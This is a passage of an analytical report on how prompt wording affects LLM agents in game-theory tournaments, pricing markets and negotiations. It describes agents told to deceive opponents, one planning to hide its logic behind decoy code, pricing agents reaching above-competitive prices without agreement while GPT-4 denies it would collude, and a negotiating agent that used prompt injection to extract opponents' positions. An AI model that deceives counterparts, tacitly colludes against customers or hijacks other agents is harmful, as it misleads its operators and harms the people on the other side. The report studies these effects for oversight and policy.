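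Noise hurt Claude's strategies most. Under the Default format, its cooperative strategies earned 2.99 per round against each other without noise and 2.07 with it. An accidental defection can set off a chain of retaliation between two tit-for-tat-like strategies, and Claude's were evidently poor at ending one. Under the Prose format they still earned 2.51 with noise, perhaps because a real-life setting made it easier to allow for accidents. The change to Prose also removed most of the difference between the three attitudes under noise. Their strategies earned nearly equal amounts, so the researchers infer that they behaved much alike.

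### How a strategy spreads

Suppose that users copy whichever attitude earns more. The attitude that prevails then depends on how common each one is at the start, as a simple example shows. Over ten rounds, as before, tit-for-tat earns 30 points against itself and 9 against a constant defector, which earns 14 against tit-for-tat and 10 against another defector. If a share x of a large population plays tit-for-tat and opponents meet at random, the average scores are

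tit-for-tat: 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x

constant defection: 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x.

Tit-for-tat earns more when 17x > 1, so it spreads if its share exceeds 1/17, or about 6 per cent, and dies out below that. For n rounds, the threshold is 1/(2n − 3). It falls as matches get longer because tit-for-tat loses to a defector only once but gains from cooperation in every round.

In a small population, chance also affects which attitude survives. Willis and colleagues used a Moran process, a standard model from evolutionary theory, with 12 players. In each round, every player plays all the others. The computer then picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its score, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. This repeats until only one attitude is left.

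In such a population, a lone tit-for-tat player among eleven defectors scores 99 in total against their 114, since it has nobody to cooperate with. With two tit-for-tat players the scores are 120 and 118. A lone player therefore starts at a disadvantage, but if luck gives it one copy, selection begins to help it. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, proved that a single tit-for-tat player can take over a population of defectors with a better probability than chance alone would give. Here that probability is about 16 per cent, compared with 1/12, or 8 per cent, if scores made no difference. (The formula is 1 / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂⋯r₁₁), where rᵢ is a defector's score divided by a tit-for-tat player's when there are i of the latter.)

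The same calculation works for the strategies that the models wrote. If only the aggressive and cooperative strategies from the Default format compete, the payoffs in the table imply that cooperation spreads once its share exceeds about 22 per cent for ChatGPT-4o and 9 per cent for Claude. For pure tit-for-tat in a 1,000-round match, the threshold would be 1 in 1,997, or about 0.05 per cent. ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies needed a much larger share because aggressive opponents exploited them repeatedly, whereas they could have exploited tit-for-tat only once.

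This helps explain the simulation results. In a population that began with eight aggressive players, two cooperative and two neutral, aggression would win 67 per cent of runs by chance alone. Under Default, it won 66 per cent with ChatGPT-4o and 36 per cent with Claude. With ChatGPT-4o's payoffs, all three attitudes earn an average of 1.94 points per round in that starting population, so selection initially favours none of them. With Claude's payoffs, aggressive players earn 1.51 points and the others at least 1.84.

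When the three attitudes began with four players each, aggression won less often than the 33 per cent expected by chance. With ChatGPT-4o, it won 14 per cent of the time under Default, 19 per cent under Refine and 13 per cent under Prose. With Claude, it won 4 per cent of the time under Default and 16 per cent under Refine.

Noise generally raised these figures. The researchers suggest that noise hides aggression, since an opponent can't tell a deliberate defection from an accident. Another possible explanation is that noise narrowed the differences in payoff and left more to chance. With Claude, Refine and noise, the aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes won 37, 34 and 29 of 100 runs, which is not significantly different from an even split.

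The design also makes every victory permanent, because an attitude that has died out can't return. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, allowed new players to appear with any of three strategies and found that populations cycled among constant defection, constant cooperation and tit-for-tat. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* describes how this can happen. Unconditional cooperators displace tit-for-tat because they don't get into rounds of retaliation after a mistake, and defectors then exploit the cooperators. A win in a Moran process is therefore a poor predictor of a population's long-run behavior.

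### Selfish and collective strategies in larger groups

Three of the four researchers reused the method with newer models and larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all small, inexpensive models, at a low reasoning setting. Each model wrote its own code. The attitude was now either Collective or Selfish. The prompts expressed Collective as "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial", and Selfish as "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" or "selfish". The models wrote 9,216 strategies, 512 for each combination of model, attitude and game.

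The three games lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes. Players who don't contribute keep one unit whatever happens.
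- In the common pool game, players harvest a shared stock with restraint or intensively. The stock regrows, but if everyone harvests a full stock intensively, it is gone after one round.

The researchers compared the strategies by running each one against every possible sequence of opponents' behaviour in a four-player, seven-round game. The table shows average cooperation under the Collective prompts, then under the Selfish ones.

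| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68%, 8% | 79%, 19% | 51%, 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39%, 14% | 70%, 22% | 33%, 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67%, 9% | 91%, 24% | 67%, 15% |

The attitude in the prompt moved cooperation in the stated direction in all nine cases, but the effect looks smaller when compared with the differences between models. In the public goods game, replacing Claude with Gemini under a Collective prompt lowered cooperation by 29 points, while switching Gemini from a Collective to a Selfish prompt lowered it by 25. In the common pool game, Gemini's Collective strategies cooperated in 33 per cent of cases and Claude's Selfish strategies in 28 per cent.

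The choice of synonym mattered too. In the common pool game, strategies written under the word "collective" resembled the Selfish strategies more than those written under the other three Collective words. This happened with all three models, though only narrowly with GPT. An operator who tested "prosocial" and then used "collective" would have unintentionally changed how the agent played.

Even when the "Collective" label made a model's strategies cooperative, they did not always serve the group's welfare. In the collective risk game with four players, two contributors secure the benefit and the group receives 10 units in total. If all four contribute, it receives only 8, because the extra contributions add no benefit. The Collective strategies often contributed when they didn't need to, and groups did best when only about half their members had Collective prompts.

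The researchers also simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude. In every generation a user compared payoffs with one other user and copied that user's choice with probability

1 / (1 + e^−d),

where d is the other user's payoff minus their own, after scaling all payoffs to run from 0 to 1. Users with equal payoffs therefore copied each other half the time, and even the largest possible gap raised the probability to only 73 per cent. A small rate of random change kept every option available.

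When agents played in groups of 64, 81 to 91 per cent of users ended up with Selfish prompts, depending on the game. Welfare, on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent), fell from 65 per cent in groups of four to 4 per cent in groups of 64 in the public goods game, from 57 to 23 per cent in the collective risk game, and from 91 to 15 per cent in the common pool game. Part of the reason is that an agent gets back half of each unit it contributes to the public good in a group of four but only 1/32 in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing is almost twice as large.

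Small groups did well in the common pool game more because of the model than because of the attitude in the prompt. Gemini ended up with 84 per cent of users, split almost evenly between Collective and Selfish prompts, because its strategies preserved the stock in groups of four under either prompt. Gemini did badly in groups of 64, where even an entirely Collective group of its strategies reached only half the possible welfare.

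### Programs that read each other

In the studies by Willis and his co-authors, no program had access to its opponent's strategy. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) removed that restriction. In an open-source game, players submit programs, and each program receives the other's code before choosing a move. This can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself gives the other player a reason to submit the same program.

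All the agents ran on Kimi-K2, an openly available model. In each of ten stages, an agent wrote a plan, turned it into a program and let the program play ten rounds. Before writing its next program, it could study the opponent's previous one. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing, in the prisoner's dilemma and in the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid where red and blue coins appear. A player gains one point for taking any coin, but the opponent loses two points if the coin is the opponent's colour.

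All three objectives began with the words "Your objective is to maximize your final score." They then diverged:

- The plain version told the agent to be efficient and strategic and to defend its score.
- The cooperative version told it to cooperate wherever possible, not to deceive or harm the opponent, and to defend itself if necessary.
- The deceptive version invited it to mislead the opponent wherever that would help, including through the appearance of its code.

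GPT-4o then classified how each program responded to the opponent's previous one. Agents with the cooperative objective mostly defended against the opponent's methods, sometimes copied its logic and rarely tried to exploit it. Agents with the deceptive objective tried to exploit the opponent most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. The plain objective produced a mix of exploitation and defence.

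This is weaker evidence than it appears that the objective shaped the strategy, because the classifications partly reflect the wording of the prompts. The deceptive prompt told agents to describe any deception in their plans, and GPT-4o had access to those plans when it classified the strategies. The cooperative prompt likewise mentioned defence. Payoffs, which don't depend on a judge, differed less than the descriptions did. Agents of all three types generally earned most against cooperative opponents, but plain and deceptive agents exploited those opponents only moderately. Deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents.

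Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the payoffs to simulate a population in which a type grows when it earns more than average:

growth rate of a type = its share × (its payoff − the average payoff).

In the Coin Game, the plain objective displaced the other two. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive objective, depending on where it started, much as the population in the earlier example can settle on either tit-for-tat or constant defection. No objective was best in both games. The experiment used only one model and one wording per objective, so it can't show how much these results depend on either.

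### Reading a strategy before play

These methods are useful in practice because an operator can examine a strategy before it does any harm. For example, Willis and colleagues print in full a typical Selfish strategy that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote for the public goods game. It defects in the first round and defects permanently after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half the opponents cooperated. A reader can work out from this that a group of identical copies would never cooperate. In the simulations, groups with a majority of GPT's Selfish strategies did come close to the worst possible welfare.

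An agent's plan can also show that its goal has changed. One deceptive agent's objective in the Coin Game was to maximise its score, but its plan ranked moves by the margin of victory, its own points minus the opponent's. This would have been hard to establish from its moves alone.

The same agent's program did not match its plan. The agent planned to simulate the opponent's next move and to hide this behind a decoy function and misleading comments. The finished program had neither, and the simulation was plainly visible. The prompt for the coding step forbade comments, which may explain part of the difference. An operator who read only the plan would have expected a deceptive program and got a fairly transparent one. An innocent plan followed by harmful code would matter more, so the program itself needs checking.

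Models can help with the checking, but they make mistakes. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave several models 239 human-written programs and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time. The models made more errors on programs that use randomness. The researchers found the correct answers by running the programs, which an operator can also do.

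How much we can learn about an agent from this evidence depends on what the operator deploys. If the operator deploys the program, the agent will play by the inspected rule, at least until someone rewrites it. In the open-source games, the agents rewrote their programs at every stage, so approval of one version would not have covered the next. GPT-4o judged only about 10 per cent of the later programs to be independent of the opponent's previous program.

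If the operator deploys a live model that chooses each move itself, the written strategy is only a forecast of how it will play. Willis and colleagues chose their method partly because models playing move by move can fail to notice even that an opponent is copying them. A model may therefore write tit-for-tat competently but play it badly. GPT-4 similarly made correct predictions in the Battle of the Sexes but failed to act on them. A live agent also receives new text during the game, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, concludes that additional information in the prompt can shift models' play relatively easily. None of the three strategy-writing experiments had the same models play live under the same attitudes, so how much their live play would differ from their written strategies is unknown. Researchers could easily measure this by running the written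 program and the live agent against the same opponents and counting the rounds in which their moves differ.

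## Pricing agents with the same profit goal and different wording

Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted pricing tools that use generative AI. The obvious goal for such a tool is profit. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) kept that goal fixed and varied the wording around it in the prompt. They have updated the paper with newer models, most recently in August 2026.

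### The pricing game

Two agents each set the price of one firm's product for 300 periods. They can't exchange messages, so they can't openly agree to fix prices. Before each decision, an agent receives both firms' prices and its own sales and profit for up to 100 past periods, along with the notes it wrote to itself in the previous period. It knows that each unit costs 1 to make, but it has to learn from experience how customers respond to prices.

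If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

q₁ = 100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

units and earns a profit of (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The 2 is the quality of each product, the 4 sets how strongly customers react to price, and the final 1 stands for customers who buy from neither firm. (In two-thirds of the runs, the researchers multiplied all money amounts by 3.2 or 10, in case the model reacted to the size of the numbers. The figures below undo this.)

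Two prices serve as benchmarks. The competitive price, 1.47, is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The monopoly price, 1.92, is what one owner of both firms would charge. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives them from the demand formula. If s is one firm's share of all potential customers, then

competitive price = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − s)

monopoly price = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − 2s).

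The share depends on the price, so a computer has to solve each equation numerically. The equations differ because a separate firm that raises its price loses some customers to its rival, while an owner of both firms keeps those customers.

If the firms could choose only between these two prices, they would be playing a prisoner's dilemma. The demand formula gives these profits per period, with the first firm's profit listed first:

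| | Second firm charges 1.92 | Second firm charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| First firm charges 1.92 | 34, 34 | 12, 37 |
| First firm charges 1.47 | 37, 12 | 22, 22 |

Agents can choose any price, and the most profitable reply to a rival charging 1.92 is about 1.66, which earns 41. If the rival would respond to this cut by charging 1.47 forever, the cut gains 7 once and loses about 12 in every later period. That is worthwhile only if the firm values each period's profit at less than about 0.4 times the previous period's. A patient firm that expects such retaliation should therefore keep its price high, even if it cares only about its own profit.

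### Two wordings of one goal

Both prompts make maximising the user's long-run profit the agent's "TOP PRIORITY", and both tell it to explore many pricing strategies. The researchers call the prompts P1 and P2, but this report calls them the profit wording and the sales wording, after the remark that each adds.

| | Profit wording (P1) | Sales wording (P2) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of exploration | No further detail | "including possibly risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes" |
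| Remark to keep in mind | "you should not take actions which undermine profitability" | "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold" |
| When to settle on a strategy | Nothing | Only once confident that it yields the most profit |

The main experiment used GPT-4, which had reliably found the best price in a test without a competitor. The researchers ran each wording 21 times and measured the last 50 periods of each run. Under the sales wording, the average price was 1.69, a little under halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The average profit was 28.6 per firm, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price and 33.8 at the monopoly price. The profit wording led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to the monopoly maximum.

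The sales remark gave GPT-4 no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether a price below the competitor's typically sells more, agents with either wording answered yes 20 times out of 20. The remark apparently led the agents to act on information they already had.

But the two prompts differ in three ways, so this experiment can't show which words mattered. An auction experiment by the same researchers changed only one remark in the prompt. Two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item that both valued equally, and the winner paid its own bid. One version of the prompt pointed out that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other that higher bids are more likely to win, both of which are true. Agents given the first remark often bid well below the item's value and earned 11.5 per cent of it on average. Agents given the second remark bid almost the full value and earned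 0.6 per cent.

### Other markets and newer models

The price gap between the wordings remained when demand varied at random. When one firm had a better product, prices stayed above the competitive level under both wordings, but the gap was only marginally significant, with 12 runs per wording.

The researchers also tested an agent with the profit wording against one with the sales wording. Both still charged more than the competitive price. The profit-worded agent charged more than its rival and earned less, because customers moved to the cheaper product. When both firms used the same wording, however, they earned more with the profit wording.

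In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the runs with the profit wording using GPT-5.2, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2025. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, so GPT-4 is not the only model that sets high prices. They did not report runs with the sales wording, so we can't tell from this test whether GPT-5.2 is as sensitive to wording as GPT-4 was.

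Evidence from other models on the effect of wording is mixed. Garra used the same two prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1 and again found higher prices and profits with the profit wording, though prices were lower overall. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs with the profit wording and 29 per cent with the sales wording. The average price with the sales wording was below the competitive level.

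In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared a profit-only prompt with one that added a remark about lower prices and sales. They scored profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. With three firms, the remark lowered GPT-5's score from 0.38 to 0.16 and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0.02 to 0.35. These changes and a smaller one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were not statistically significant, but with only three runs per prompt, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The remark did have significant effects on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

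Differences between models were much larger. With two firms, average scores across the prompts ranged from 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to −2.20 for Llama 3.1 8B, which priced so low that it earned far less than a competitive firm would.

Except for the one that mixed the two wordings, all these markets used identical agents, which may exaggerate the danger of collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that open models priced 22 per cent above the competitive level, but only 10 per cent when the agents differed in patience and 7 per cent when they had unequal access to data. Adding competitors also brought the high prices down, but differences in model size did not, because the smaller and larger models settled into leader and follower roles.

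### Why prices rise without an instruction to collude

A patient firm may keep its price high because it expects a cut to start a price war. Fish and colleagues looked for this reasoning in the plans that their GPT-4 agents wrote. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and an automatic comparison of meanings classified 221 of those as expressing a wish to avoid one. About 60 per cent of the 221 came from agents with the profit wording.

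A model's written reasons may not affect its choices, so the researchers tested whether changing an agent's written plan affected prices. They returned each run to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039. When they inserted sentences about undercutting the competitor instead, prices fell by 0.038. Erasing the notes can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions, because the researchers erased them in both cases.

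Inserting a fear of price wars had more effect on agents with the sales wording (0.058) than on those with the profit wording (0.020). Sentences about undercutting had more effect on agents with the profit wording. This fits the idea that the profit wording had already pushed its agents towards fearing price wars, and the sales wording had pushed its agents towards undercutting. But the effects are small, and price wars appear in fewer than 0.3 per cent of the sentences, so this fear is probably only part of the explanation.

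Fish and colleagues also estimated how the agents reacted to each other's prices. When a competitor's price was 10 cents lower, a profit-worded agent's next price was about 1 cent lower on average, and a sales-worded agent's was about 0.2 cents lower. The researchers consider this consistent with rewarding high prices and punishing low ones, and the response persists for several periods, but it would be a mild punishment. If a firm permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and its profit-worded rival reacted at the average rate, the rival would end up charging about 1.87. The first firm would then earn 39 per period instead of 34, so an agent that feared a ruinous price war would have overestimated its rival's reaction.

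High prices may also persist because agents start high and stop adjusting. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, gave four inexpensive models a short profit-only prompt in a four-firm version of the market. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 2.50, both far above that market's monopoly price of 2.05. Both models lowered their prices for about 30 periods and then almost stopped. After that, they responded with a cut only about one time in five when a rival newly undercut them. A rival could have exploited this, but no firm does so if they have all stopped adjusting.

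### Did the agents simply follow the goal?

An operator could object that the stated goal predicted the result well. The prompt stated profit as the goal, the agents found that high prices are profitable, and GPT-4 earned more than the competitive profit under both wordings.

The stated profit goal predicted that GPT-4 would seek profit and, roughly, that it would succeed, but not what price it would charge. Two GPT-4 agents with this goal might charge either 1.69 or over 1.92, depending on remarks in the prompt that leave the goal unchanged. The goal also doesn't determine which of the two wordings is better, since the one that earns more depends on the rival's wording.

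The goal predicts even less about pricing when the model varies. Lee measured how much of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing each model obtained when it ran all four firms. Claude obtained 79 per cent, Gemini 72 per cent and DeepSeek 24 per cent. GPT-5 nano earned less than the competitive profit because its average price, 2.62, was so high that customers stopped buying. Four Gemini runs also priced too high, staying at 3.00 and earning less than half the competitive profit, while the agents' notes described a stable cooperative equilibrium.

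Neither a high price nor a low one therefore proves that an agent is serving its goal well. DeepSeek-V3.1 under the sales wording priced below the competitive level on average, where both firms would earn more by raising their prices together. Someone who knew only that these agents were told to maximise profit could not have ruled out price wars, ordinary competition, near-monopoly pricing or prices too high to be profitable.

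### Instructions meant to lower prices

Fish and colleagues also changed the goal itself, adding to the sales wording that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. This barely changed prices, which averaged 1.685 in 12 runs with GPT-4, compared with 1.689 without the addition. Lower prices might have been expected, because an impatient firm has less to fear from a price war. But the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars, and the researchers speculate that mentioning the future made the model consider it more.

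The instruction gave no discount rate for later profit, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4 ignored it. A firm that values a dollar of profit in each period at 0.9 times a dollar in the period before prefers its money sooner, but it can still have good reason to keep prices high, because 0.9 is above the threshold of about 0.4 in the earlier example.

Garra compared three other measures in the DeepSeek market. The first was a warning in the prompt that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices "may trigger intervention or penalties". The second was a hidden penalty subtracted from a firm's profit, equal to the estimated chance that a regulator would detect overcharging multiplied by the firm's accumulated overcharges. The agents saw only the reduced profit, not the formula. The third was a new seller that chose its prices at random from a narrow range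 around 1.47.

| Measure | Average price, profit wording | Runs above competitive price | Average price, sales wording | Runs above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 | 4 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 | 2 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 0 of 7 | 1.29 | 0 of 7 |

The competitive price is 1.47 in the first three rows and about 1.39 in the last, because a third seller makes the market more competitive. The warning removed a little over half of the profit-worded agents' excess over the competitive price, but six of the seven runs still ended above that price. The gap between the wordings also narrowed partly because prices under the sales wording rose slightly, though with seven runs per cell that rise may be chance. Garra describes the results as exploratory.

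In this market, a remark about selling more lowered prices further than a threat of penalties did. Profit-worded agents given the threat charged 1.58, compared with 1.40 for sales-worded agents without it. The remark was less effective with GPT-4, whose sales-worded agents stayed well above the competitive price.

Garra also reports that the warning reduced the number of sentences about price wars in the agents' plans from 1,610 to 503. But the first figure appears to come from three times as many runs, which would explain the whole difference.

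A written rule did worse in *Institutional AI* (2026), which compared a prohibition in the prompt with outside enforcement in a market where two firms choose how much to produce. According to Lee's summary, only enforcement reduced collusion. The market, the models and the text all differed from Garra's, so it's unclear why Garra's instruction had some effect and this one had none. In both experiments, changing what the agents earned worked better than telling them how to behave. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but an operator can't do that through a prompt.

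### What a prompt reveals about intent

Antitrust law generally requires an agreement between firms, as Lee notes, and these agents made none. Fish and colleagues use "collusion" more broadly, to cover any outcome in which learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without being designed to by a human.

A regulator reading the two GPT-4 prompts would find an ordinary commercial goal in both. The only hostile-sounding phrase, an invitation to try "risky or aggressive" options, is in the prompt that led to lower prices. The more harmful prompt only instructs the agent not to undermine profitability, which most firms would consider common sense.

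Merchants also can't reliably find out whether a model will overcharge by asking it whether it will collude. Fish and colleagues imagine a merchant who wants to price fairly and asks this question. When they put such a question to GPT-4 through ChatGPT in October 2024, it answered that it would not collude and called the practice illegal and unethical. That answer may be accurate about making deals with other sellers, but the merchant wouldn't learn from it that GPT-4 tends to keep prices high without a deal. Several merchants could get the same answer and all overcharge their customers in good faith.

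Enforcers may not accept a company's ignorance of its pricing agents as an excuse. In a speech in May 2026, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said that a company can't claim to have a serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. "'The model did it' is not compliance," he added. The speech is not a legal ruling, but it puts the burden on firms to examine their agents' behaviour as well as their prompts.

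It is also hard to assign blame from conduct. When Lee mixed models in one market, Gemini tended to keep prices high, while DeepSeek and Claude charged slightly less and earned more. A rule that punished whoever raised the price would miss the firms that gained most. Intent is even harder to establish, because a merchant who never tested a prompt could be using the same text as one who tried ten wordings and kept the one that led to the highest prices. An investigator would need records of what each merchant had tested to tell them apart.

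## Bargaining agents told to be tough or friendly

The pricing agents could not talk to each other. Agents that bargain in ordinary language can plead, flatter, threaten and bluff, so their operators can also tell them what manner to adopt. An operator who writes "negotiate hard" presumably expects a better price. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found no clear sign that such instructions led to better prices in a market with real goods, but in experiments with invented goods, an agent's manner made a difference.

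### A market for employees' belongings

In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each interview took less than ten minutes. Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt for each person's agent and gave everyone $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting the people they represented.

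Some employees had firm views about how their agents should negotiate. Mark wanted his colleagues to think of him as "nice and not a haggler". Brian told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Rowan asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and its participants later met to exchange the goods. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The four markets together produced 782 deals at an average price of about $20.

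The choice of model affected the results. A person represented by Opus made about two more deals than one represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. (Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an experiment in which weaker seller agents lost up to 14 per cent of their profit.) The participants didn't notice the difference, and gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides. This suggests that a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that an agent bargained well.

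### What the aggressive instructions changed

Anthropic had Claude read the interview transcripts and judge whether each participant had asked their agent to negotiate aggressively. Items from sellers who had asked for this were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell (p = 0.43), and buyers who had asked for it paid $0.56 more (p = 0.778). If the instruction had no effect, differences at least this large in either direction would occur about 43% and 78% of the time, so neither result is good evidence that it had one.

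Aggressive sellers got roughly $6 more for the items they sold. But in their interviews they had named asking prices about $26 higher on average, which explained almost all of the difference. After Anthropic controlled for asking price, the remaining effect was $0.95 (p = 0.275).

It is not clear what the $0.95 measures. Anthropic gives it in dollars but describes the outcome in that calculation as a fraction,

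(sale price − seller's minimum) / (asking price − seller's minimum),

which has no unit. Either the description or the dollar sign must be wrong, so the size of this effect is uncertain, although it was not statistically significant.

The adjustment is also open to question. It is correct if the aggressive sellers owned more expensive things. But if they asked for more as a way of bargaining hard, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to measure. Suppose two people sell identical desks and would each accept $20. One asks for $40 and gets $30, and the other asks for $60 and gets $40. Both capture half the gap between their minimum and their asking price, so the fraction is the same, even though the second seller earned $10 more.

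### How much the null results rule out

The table gives approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets, calculated from each estimate and its p-value. Each interval is a range of true effects that would fit the data reasonably well.

| Outcome | Aggressive instruction | Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells, in percentage points | +5.2 (−7.7 to +18.1) | +6.6 (−0.2 to +13.5) |
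| Price a seller gets | +$0.95, if the unit is dollars (−$0.80 to +$2.70) | +$2.68 (+$0.30 to +$5.10) |
| Price a buyer pays | +$0.56 (−$3.30 to +$4.50) | −$2.45 (−$4.40 to −$0.50) |

The data can't rule out that an aggressive instruction saved buyers $3 per item, which is more than the estimated saving from using Opus. The estimated effects of an aggressive instruction and of using Opus on the chance of a sale are nearly the same size. Anthropic concludes that model quality "mattered much more" than instructions. The price estimates point that way, but they are too imprecise to establish it.

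The imprecision comes from the experiment's design. Anthropic randomly assigned the models but not the bargaining manner. Of the participants who answered its survey, 28 had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so it could compare the same person's results under both models. Each person's instructions stayed the same in all four markets, so repeating the market added evidence about the models but still tested only 69 sets of instructions. People who ask for aggression may also own different things or set different minimum prices. Claude's yes-or-no classification grouped requests for friendliness with no request at all, and it may contain errors. The participants were volunteers trading with their own colleagues, in a market that Anthropic had not made especially competitive. Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot and says it does not settle the question of prompting.

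The agents did follow instructions about style. Rowan's agent, playing a cowboy, tipped its hat, wiped away tears and gazed into the sunset. When another agent offered it a folding bike for around $75, it complained of its worn-out boots and proposed $55. The other agent suggested $65 and Rowan's agent accepted, so despite the theatrics they simply split the difference. In another of the four markets, Rowan's agent got the same bike for $38 because Haiku was selling it. Rowan's agent had also advertised that it had up to $100 to spend. A careful bargainer would keep that quiet, but it probably did little harm because everyone had started with the same budget.

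### Warm agents close more deals

Some of the evidence that manner matters comes from a much larger experiment. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people wrote prompts for agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and the agents conducted 180,098 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan, which dates the competition to February 2025, many entrants assumed that a ruthless agent would do best.

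In the final round, each agent met every other agent twice in each of three scenarios. One was the sale of a chair, where a better price for one side was worse for the other. The others were a rental contract and a job offer, which covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. Entrants had practised on similar cases, but each had to use one prompt for all three scenarios, so they could describe a manner or a method but not a price limit that would suit every case.

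GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and for dominance (firmness and assertiveness). The researchers then fitted

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error.

Overall, warm agents earned more than cold ones, but they earned less per deal in the scenarios with several issues. An earlier analysis by the same researchers, based on about 120,000 negotiations, gives an idea of the sizes. For an agent with a dominance score of zero in those scenarios, it implies the following:

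| | Warmth 0 | Warmth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | 57% | 73% |
| Average points when there is a deal | 1,804 | 1,744 |
| Average points over all negotiations | 1,199 | 1,458 |

Agents given the warmest prompt earned about 3 per cent fewer points per deal than agents given the coldest, but their overall average was about 22 per cent higher because their talks broke down less often.

Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that dominance also makes talks more likely to fail, but the evidence for this is weaker. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal, but in the earlier analysis the direct link between dominance and reaching a deal was close to zero.

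In the same analysis, warmth and dominance together accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variation in points in the scenarios with several issues. Much of the rest may come from the opponent, the side the agent represented and chance. As with Phelps and Russell's roles, a difference in averages therefore does little to help predict a single result.

The entrants also chose their own level of warmth, so the warm prompts may have been better in other ways. One prompt, called "Loser", read "Be the worst negotiator possible". It scored zero for both warmth and dominance, so it counts as a cold agent in the analysis. A cold score can therefore reflect a bad prompt instead of an unfriendly one, though a single joke entry can't explain the result.

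The most successful prompts did more than set a tough or friendly tone. The agent that captured the most value for itself used prompt injection, putting text in its messages that the other model treated as an instruction. This made opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent then proposed something worse than it had revealed, the agent asked how it was supposed to do that. Its opponents' ratings of the experience were among the lowest 4 per cent. The prompt with the best results overall told its agent to work out in detail its priorities, its acceptable price range and the other side's likely interests before talking, and to keep this analysis hidden. That agent reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations and also ranked near the top for the value it claimed.

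### One car and many prompts

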